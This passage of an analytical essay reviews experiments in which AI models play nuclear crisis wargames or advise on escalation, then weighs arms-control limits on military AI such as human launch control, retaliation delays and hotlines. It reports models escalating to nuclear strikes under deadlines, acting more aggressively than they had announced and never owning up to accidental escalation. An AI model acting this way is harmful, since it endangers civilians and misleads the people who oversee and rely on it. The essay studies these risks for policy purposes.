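No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, about 7 per cent of the time.

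A model's announcements were a poor guide to what it would do in the later stages of a crisis. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once its actions scored above 200, it usually went further than it had announced. Accidental escalation happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

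### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Four of Payne's seven scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in those. Its median peak was 175 in the scenarios without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median peak was 900, midway between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to attack them. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

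Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. On this view, training gave the model a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. He could not test this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

### The "strictly limited" strike

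The closest thing to a limited nuclear option came in a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a deadline of turn 20. Each side was told that its opponent was plotting to overthrow its government, that defeat would end the nation's independence, and that in such a case "all options must be considered".

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional assault. By turn 19, it was losing territory, which it called the only measure of victory, and it predicted that Gemini would expand its use of nuclear weapons.

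GPT-5.2 chose several low-yield nuclear strikes on troops, supply points and artillery inside the disputed territory, meant to force a halt before the final turn. It ruled out population centres and targets deep in the enemy's homeland, and described the attack as "strictly limited to military targets". Dornan and colleagues would have recognised much of this plan. But the menu option it picked also included a threat of strategic attack, so the attack was less limited than described.

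GPT-5.2 usually didn't carry out its threats, so Gemini treated the danger of nuclear war as a bluff and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a limited strike, at 725 on the ladder, but the accident rule raised it three rungs to 1,000. That made it an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, which ended the game.

GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear campaign that turn, but under the rules Gemini would see the announcement only after both sides had moved. Dornan and colleagues wanted a message before the strike, then a pause and an offer of terms. The rules prevented the advance message, and the accident ended the game before there could be a pause or an offer. The game is therefore poor evidence about whether a limited strike can stop a war, and works better as an illustration of Ball's warning that an enemy judges a strike by the weapons that land.

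The accident was also unlikely. If an accident had a 10 per cent chance of happening and was equally likely to raise a move by one, two or three rungs, a strike at 725 had about a one-in-30 chance of becoming all-out war. Payne chose these odds for the game, and they are not an estimate of how often real strikes go wrong. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make a move more severe, that they caused two of the three all-out wars, and that Payne's totals mix accidents with the models' own choices. Payne's main text explains what happened, but several of his footnotes wrongly say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

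### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring gave the models good reason to escalate. Territory moved according to the gap between the two sides' actions, and civilian deaths did not count towards the result. If one side launched a tactical nuclear strike while the other made an all-out conventional effort, the gap was 350 points, whereas the whole range of conventional pressure spanned fewer than 100. The models could not see these numbers, but they could see territory change hands after each turn. A concession would almost always have lost territory, so it is unsurprising that no model made one.

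Another rule more than doubled the score for a threat against cities once somebody had used a nuclear weapon, raising it from 350 to its full 850 or 950. Payne intended the rule to preserve Kahn's firebreak by making words count for less than actions, but it also made crossing the nuclear threshold more useful.

Nuclear war was also winnable under the rules. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that attacked alone could win on territory before its victim fired its surviving missiles. For a real government, the enemy's submarines would be the main reason not to attack.

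The effect of deadlines is uncertain because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without them, and the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In that scenario, Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out war by turn 4. Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions because its intelligence had significant gaps, and it went on to win. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. He does mention that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, but he gives no figures.

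Twenty-one games are also too few to show that a model will never take a given action. Claude did not choose all-out war in any of its 14 games, but a model that chose it in one game out of ten, on average, would still have a 23 per cent chance of avoiding it in all 14.

Finally, no people played Payne's game. American officials in the Cold War games that Pauly studied were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they played under different rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who chose from the same menus in four policy exercises. The best-matching models agreed with the students on just over half of first-round choices, but no model agreed on more than a third of second-round choices. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so some escalation may come from the way such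 exercises unfold, whoever is playing.

### A test without a winner

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models without an opponent, a score or a need to win. The team, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real country to do one of five things: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

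The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

This looks very different from nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but part of the gap comes from what each experiment counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one nuclear strike would be

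1 − 0.98³² = 0.48.

A model that almost never recommends nuclear use could still cause it in about half of long crises if it made every decision. To reach the 95 per cent seen in Payne's game, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent, so the models in that game did behave more aggressively.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, which gave the most consistent answers, also recommended nuclear use most often.

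The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time on average) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference need not be bias, because countries have different doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response had less effect. It significantly increased nuclear choices in three of the eight models, by at most eight percentage points. For GPT-5.2 the increase was about four points, far smaller than the change Payne saw under deadlines.

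The benchmark also has weaknesses. It asks one question at a time, has no human answers for comparison and does not let models negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. In those cases, they mostly proposed combining the original options or attached conditions to them.

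### What 320 games show about deadlines and talking

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests deadlines more cleanly, though its game has no ladder. In each period, two models choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The instructions rank the outcomes from best to worst as attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played 20 games each in four versions.

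| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Public messages allowed | 42.5% |
| Players know the game lasts exactly ten periods | 100% |

The first and last versions differed only in what the players knew about when the game would end. Anthropic's Sonnet started no wars in the first version, but all 20 of its games ended in war when it knew the end point. This supports Payne's view that a deadline can change a model's behaviour.

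The models may have escalated for different reasons in the two sets of games, though. GPT-5.2 often escalated late in Payne's games, when it was about to lose. In Chupilkin's games with a known end, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. The models often cited the textbook argument that both sides will attack in the last period, so there is no point in cooperating in the one before it, and so on back to the start. They may have been repeating game theory they had read rather than responding to pressure.

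When the models could send each other messages, the number of wars that began in the first period fell from 51 to 33, even though no message could be read until the second. The prospect of exchanging messages apparently made the models more likely to wait. Chupilkin credits the messages with helping the models signal their intentions and return each other's restraint, but almost all the wars in both versions began before a message could be read.

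### Whether the goal or the model causes escalation

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, answered Payne with a small experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

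League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot separate the effect of goals from the effect of letting models choose their moves freely. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained only on Soviet public statements, for example, would miss the General Staff's private planning for limited strikes.

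A third experiment shows that whether a model recommends a nuclear strike depends on both the goal it is given and the model itself. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose leaders "expect you to WIN". The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch every time in English. With the two countries evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 93 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, so a test of one model is weak evidence of how even another model from the same company will behave.

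Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. When Claude's side was already winning, Sonnet recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, and telling it to reason in Japanese instead lowered it to 37 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
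|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis against another nuclear power | Reached 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with defeat approaching | Reached 450 or more in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single question, no instruction to win | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Told to win, no possible retaliation | Recommended launch in every English run |

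These results do not show that AI is generally eager to use nuclear weapons, or that it generally respects the nuclear taboo. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games reveal little about real escalation, and uses more concrete scenarios. But the finding about goals is not very reassuring, because a military staff always works towards an objective. A commander who asks a model how to retake an island gives it a goal much like the one that led League and Dawson's players to use nuclear weapons. The model might need to be told that the commander also wants to avoid a nuclear war, which a human officer would assume.

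Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. Touchent tested some more recent ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, and found large differences between them, so there is little reason to expect all later models to behave alike.

### Advisers and commanders

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists. His own experiment tested models as commanders, since whatever a model chose took effect unless an accident changed it. The studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice, but nobody received it, so they could not measure how it would affect a person's decision.

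A person who can refuse a model's recommendations greatly reduces the risk of nuclear use. Suppose a model recommends nuclear use in 9 per cent of its decisions, the rate that would produce Payne's result. If the model were in command, 95 per cent of crises with 32 decisions would involve nuclear use. If a leader had to approve each strike and rejected nine out of ten recommendations, the figure would fall to 25 per cent. That is still far too high, and automation bias could raise it.

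Unstable answers cause another problem when a model is used as an adviser. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who already favours the threat could then cite the model in support, and his superiors might never learn that his colleagues had received the opposite advice.

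An adviser can also do harm by leaving out options. A president can reject a strike he is offered, but he may not think of a concession that nobody has suggested. Payne's models never chose a concession. The benchmark results look better, since Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, but that option did not require a concession.

Advisers also forecast what the enemy will do. Claude's predictions were the most accurate in Payne's tournament, but it made a serious error late in one game. On turn 11 of 12, it was close to total victory over GPT-5.2 and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, because it took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game. A leader who relied on Claude's forecast would have thought the crisis was nearly over.

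## Which limits on military AI could survive distrust

A limit that two governments agree on before a crisis does not depend on anyone correctly predicting the enemy's next move. That is a good reason to replace Kahn's fine gradations with a few fixed limits. But those limits would have to work between governments that distrust each other and disagree about whether a nuclear war can be controlled.

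### What nuclear planners believe now

Russian military writers have moved away from the Soviet claim that any nuclear war must become total. In 1999 three officers writing in *Military Thought*, the Russian defence ministry's journal, described how a series of nuclear strikes could make an enemy stop fighting. The series would begin with a demonstration over empty or almost empty land, much like Kahn's rung 26, and rise in steps to a mass strike on enemy forces in the region.

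In 2020 Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds, of the American research organisation CNA, reviewed Russian military writing since the Cold War and found that conventional missiles had taken over the early steps of escalation. Russia would make threats, then hit a few valuable targets with precise conventional weapons, and use a small number of nuclear weapons if that failed. The Russian writers wanted each strike to hurt enough to change the enemy's mind without provoking an all-out reply. Kofman and his colleagues concluded that the Russian military does not think limited nuclear use necessarily leads to uncontrolled escalation.

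The military balance helps explain the change. Soviet planners expected to win a conventional war in Europe, whereas Russian planners fear losing a long one against NATO. They therefore benefit if NATO believes that Russia might use a few nuclear weapons and then stop. Their articles may exaggerate Russia's confidence for this reason, just as Soviet propaganda exaggerated Soviet inflexibility.

Chinese strategists are closer to the old Soviet position. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. Under its doctrine, China planned only for retaliation and had no clear plans for limited nuclear use. Yet the same experts were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear, because they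 thought the danger of uncontrolled escalation would restrain both governments.

Soviet officers had similar doubts about nuclear war, but they thought NATO might well start one if it was losing. Cunningham and Fravel worry that Chinese leaders, who are more confident, could miss the signs that a conventional war was about to turn nuclear. American experts worry more about this kind of accidental escalation but are more hopeful about keeping a nuclear war limited.

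American officials still want limited options. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, calling in August 2026 for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation. If the United States launched a small nuclear strike in a war with China, Chinese leaders would therefore have to respond to an attack that their own doctrine may have no category for.

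### The case for a few fixed limits

These differences are a serious problem for any shared escalation ladder, because a rung works as a signal only if both sides give it roughly the same meaning. A fixed limit requires much less agreement. Washington and Beijing can agree that no machine should order a nuclear strike without agreeing on what would follow one. If such a limit is built into a weapon, it also holds at machine speed and regardless of what an AI adviser recommends.

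Perry World House thinks the speed of change in AI is a smaller obstacle to a lasting agreement than some people believe. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will still be changing for years. Military AI also has commercial origins, so negotiators can refer to testing standards that are already partly public.

A harder objection to answer is that a government that trusts a few firm limits may feel safer doing anything short of them, just as India and Pakistan have become bolder with conventional weapons. Fixed limits would do little to prevent this. They are meant only to stop a smaller war from becoming nuclear by mistake or by momentum.

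How much trust a limit needs depends on what a government loses if its rival cheats. Let *t* be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep the limit. Let *B* be what the government gains by keeping it if the rival does too, and *C* what it loses by keeping it if the rival does not. The government should keep the limit if

*t* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 10 and *C* is 2, a one-in-six chance that the rival will comply is enough to justify keeping the limit. If *C* is 40 instead, the government needs to be 80 per cent sure that the rival will comply. It needs no trust if it would be better off keeping the limit even when the rival cheats.

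### Human control of nuclear use

During the Cold War, each superpower mostly managed its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. From 1962 the United States fitted nuclear weapons in Europe with locks that opened only with a code. American officials described the locks publicly, partly in the hope that Moscow would install its own. In a 1971 agreement, both governments promised to maintain their safeguards but did not specify what those safeguards had to be.

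A similar rule for AI would let software watch for missiles, draft plans and offer advice, but a launch would still require physical actions that only people could perform, such as turning keys on a circuit with no network connection.

A rival could not check whether a military AI system would stay within agreed limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show how an AI system will behave. Inspectors could understand a mechanical switch more easily than a language model, but a nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival examine its missile launch equipment.

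Cheating would bring little advantage. A government that advertised an automatic trigger would be openly breaking its promise, while a secret trigger would deter nobody and expose its owner to the risk of a war started by a malfunction. For most governments, *C* is therefore close to zero.

Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, thinks few states would hand the launch decision to AI. The exceptions are governments that fear losing their leaders and weapons in a first strike, and he would not rule it out for North Korea. He adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that, as far as he knows, Russia still has Perimeter in service. He also sees some logic in letting AI direct nuclear strikes once an all-out war has begun and the only remaining task is to destroy enemy weapons before they are fired. He admits this would be inconsistent with the 2024 US–China statement.

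The promise is therefore least reliable once a nuclear war has become total, but by then it also matters least. Before then, it helps even governments that expect any nuclear war to spread, because they have the most to lose from starting one by accident.

### No attacks on nuclear command

The Cold War offers only partial precedents for protecting nuclear command systems. A 1971 agreement required each superpower to notify the other of signs of interference with its own missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The 1972 arms control agreements forbade interference with the satellites that each side used to check compliance. Neither measure protected command posts in wartime, which both sides planned to attack.

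India and Pakistan went further in one respect, agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those installations every January, including in 2025, four months before they went to war. The lists cover sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not command posts.

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running US–China dialogue proposed protections for nuclear command systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command. Both proposals guard against a program attacking without orders,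 but they would still allow a commander to order an attack.

A complete ban on attacking nuclear command systems would be safer but much harder to maintain. The victim would probably notice a successful attack, but not necessarily the preparations. A program hidden in a command network to steal information can look just like one waiting to disable it. Conventional forces also often share radars, satellites and headquarters with nuclear ones. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists an attack that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and the United States gave a similar warning in 2018. Each government has therefore warned against attacks on its own systems without promising not to attack the other's.

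Governments could also gain more from cheating on this limit than on any other. A government that believes a nuclear war is coming and will spread has a strong reason to cripple the enemy's command first, the same reason Soviet pessimism favoured preemption. Its *C* could be very large, unless submarines or other protected forces ensure that the enemy can retaliate anyway.

A more modest version needs no agreement. Each country could put its rival's nuclear command sites on a no-strike list in its own targeting software, and require a senior official's approval to remove one. Software built to win a conventional battle efficiently may recommend striking a headquarters that also controls nuclear weapons, and commanders who are approving targets quickly may not notice. The list would help with this problem, which worries Ford more than automated launch does. But it would protect only the sites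 the country knew about. The rival could supply the missing locations, but it would be handing over a target list. India and Pakistan can exchange lists of their nuclear facilities because a reactor is hard to hide, which is not true of a mobile command post.

### No automatic retaliation across a border

In the Korean War, American commanders forbade their pilots to bomb air bases across the Yalu River in China, although enemy fighters took off from there. Both sides cheated. Some American pilots chased fighters across the river, and Soviet pilots secretly flew many of those fighters. American officials knew about the Soviet pilots but kept quiet, because publicity would have created pressure for a wider war. The limit survived these violations because neither government wanted to abandon it.

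A rule for automated weapons could use borders in the same way. A country's automated defences could shoot down anything that entered its airspace, but a person would have to order any strike on the other country's territory. Machines could then fight along a border without carrying the war deep into either country.

A government cannot see whether a person or a machine ordered a rival's retaliation, but it can see how quickly the retaliation came. A missile launched ten seconds after an attack almost certainly had no meaningful human approval. Two rival governments could therefore agree not to fire across their border within, say, 15 minutes of being attacked. A dishonest government might program its weapons to wait 15 minutes and then fire by themselves. The rule would still serve most of its purpose, because leaders on both sides would have had 15 minutes to talk or call off the strike.

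Cheating would gain a country a few minutes. Those minutes are valuable against mobile launchers, which may drive away, but less so against airfields. A country that expects the war to spread would lose little by observing the rule if its own forces could survive the delay. If they could not, it might consider even 15 minutes too long.

Geography limits the rule's usefulness between the United States and China. Their forces would probably fight at sea, where a missile can sink a ship without crossing anyone's border. Beijing also regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so negotiators would have to define the protected area without settling who owns the island.

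Cyberattacks are another difficulty because attackers often work through computers in other countries. In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. A workable rule might let programs block traffic and shut down machines on their own networks but forbid them to enter other networks without human approval. Outsiders could not easily verify compliance, but a country would still benefit from keeping its software from attacking the wrong target.

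### Pauses after a set number of exchanges

American plans for limited nuclear war included a pause after the first strike, but no one ever tested it. The Cold War's best example of a pause in actual fighting began in December 1965, when Lyndon Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam for 37 days in the hope of starting talks. No talks followed, and North Vietnam used the time to repair damage and move supplies.

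An automatic pause between machines would be much shorter. After a set number of exchanges, each side's weapons would stop attacking for ten minutes but continue to shoot down incoming missiles. The five-second halt in trading during the 2010 crash worked on the same principle. An early pause would be far more useful than a late one. If each round of fighting is 8 per cent heavier than the last, as in the earlier example, the violence grows by a factor of 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.2, after ten rounds. After 150 rounds, which take the machines ten minutes, the factor would be about 100,000 if the weapons lasted that long.

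A ten-minute pause in firing is the easiest of the limits for a rival to check, since everyone can see whether the firing has stopped, but it is also the easiest to exploit. If one side's weapons stayed idle for the full ten minutes while the other's made a move every two seconds, the second side would get 300 unanswered moves. The pause would therefore have to end automatically if one side kept attacking.

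A pause that ended at the first shot would often fail by accident. If 50 weapons took part and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of firing once after the pause began, because of a delayed order or a fault, the chance of at least one shot would be about 40 per cent.

| Shots needed to end the pause | Chance that stray shots end it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.4% |

If each side ignores the first two shots, the limit is unlikely to fail by accident, and a side that cheats gains only two free attacks. Two missiles could still sink an important ship, so a navy might accept this rule for fights between drones but not between crewed fleets.

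The number of exchanges that triggers a pause is a weak point in the rule. Schelling would have called any number arbitrary, and two computers that counted exchanges differently would stop at different times. The fine gradations that the rule is supposed to replace have the same problem. A pause at the first attack on a crewed vessel would be easier to recognise, although a government that expected the war to spread might still use the time to prepare its next attack.

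### Hotlines and incident rules

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. It proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* and Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were heading to the scene to investigate.

That message was believable because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. Messages sent over an AI hotline would be harder to believe if governments used it mainly to explain attacks afterward, since a deliberate attacker can also blame a malfunction. Advance notice of an exercise or a drone patrol is more valuable, because the other side can check the notice against what it sees.

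Jiang proposes a military hotline on which a government could say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, but the hotline would work only if the other side answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Beijing could ease the problem by authorising duty officers in advance to send a few standard messages. A message such as "We are investigating" reveals little and might be enough to delay a military response.

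The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement relied less on leaders. For years American and Soviet ships had harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The two sides left fixed minimum distances to a later committee. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents, even when political relations were bad.

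In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Rules might require drones to keep a certain distance from crewed ships, ban them from aiming weapons radar at those ships, and require their owners to announce large tests. Other navies could verify most of this with their own radar and cameras. A country that cheated would be better able to intimidate others and perhaps to watch them, but it could not disarm anyone, so *C* is small.

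Such rules also make sense for a government that expects any war to spread, because they are meant to prevent the first clash. They would do little once a war had begun, when each side may disbelieve the other's messages, as in Proud Prophet.

### What governments have agreed so far

Of the five limits, human control of nuclear use has by far the most official support. In a 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop. Britain and France joined it that year in agreeing to keep launches under human control, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). In May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to do the same, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

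China had little reason to hurry to agree. The Diplomat suggested in July that Washington might seem to be trying to persuade Beijing to make a promise the United States had already made, so China could not expect a concession in return. But on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". If looser statements are counted, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed the principle. Perry World House notes that governments have still not formally committed to giving up automated launch.

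The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another on AI in nuclear command in late 2025. The United States and Russia opposed the second, and neither resolution is binding.

American law is not much stricter. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it sets no penalty. For other weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it does not require a person to approve every attack.

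Washington and Beijing resumed talks in 2026, while other arms control was failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a replacement. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both and adds that the two armed forces want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

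The incident channel is a start, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before they have to use the channel in an emergency. The annual naval meetings after 1972 created such a habit.

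In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares these arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. She does not regard them as arms control because they restrict no weapons and include no verification or enforcement. Their aim is modest, but they suit governments that would not accept inspections.

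Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from him, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broad version might forbid the automatic missile defences that warships have carried for decades. Under the narrow one, a president could approve an operation and leave thousands of later attacks to machines.

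Bessent's remarks are the main public evidence of what the two leaders agreed. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). During the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

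### Giving the person in control time and information

All these promises are weak in the same way, because a person can be "in control" of a decision without understanding it. Ford cites press reports that Israeli officers using the Lavender targeting program in Gaza sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for its recommendations. Another report described American operators of Maven clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept." Ford says he cannot judge whether these accounts are fair.

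Maven reportedly lets an operator approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. If a proper check took five minutes, a rule requiring one would limit an operator to 12 targets an hour, fewer than without the software. An army that adopted the rule would give up the speed for which it bought the system.

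Nuclear decisions are rarer, but the planning behind them is also speeding up. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball warns that speed may weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the final decision. A president choosing among three options has limited control if nobody has properly checked how a program arrived at them.

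Ford replies that AI should be compared with what presidents have now. A president warned of an attack has a few minutes and a short list of prepared strikes. Software might let him remove a target near a city and see at once how many lives that would save. This is a good argument for AI that helps a president understand his options, but a weaker one for AI that recommends an option, because a president with four minutes left has little chance to question the recommendation.

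Washington and Beijing have not agreed on what human control means. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that participants in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries had not finished a shared glossary of AI terms. The Chinese participants had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term missing from the American list. Jiang wants a common definition so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. CNAS (2026) proposes that officials below the leaders work out what the nuclear pledge requires in practice and also discuss conventional weapons.

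A useful definition would set conditions that a staff could test in an exercise. It might require that the person deciding

- knows which parts of the warning or plan came from AI;
- has at least one source of evidence that the AI did not use;
- has a minimum time to decide, unless missiles would land sooner;
- can refuse without being punished for it.

The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship lacked at least the first of these. A rival could not verify any of them in a real crisis, but each government would have reason to adopt them for its own protection.

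In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) draws on nuclear command for safeguards that could apply to all military AI. Some ensure that weapons act only on genuine orders, for example by checking a coded signature. Others contain the damage from a failure by limiting how many weapons any one commander or computer can direct. If a faulty program controls ten drones instead of a thousand, its mistake is less likely to look like the start of a war. Still others check the order itself by requiring a second person's consent or allowing subordinates to refuse an illegal command.

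Torges expects commanders to welcome protections against hackers and faulty machines, because these keep the commander in charge. Commanders tend to resist requirements for a second person's consent or a subordinate's right to refuse, because either could stop them from doing what they want. Human soldiers have always been able to hesitate or object, even when their orders left no room for it. As drones replace soldiers, governments will have to decide whether to restore that possibility, which usually requires approval from the leaders it would restrain.
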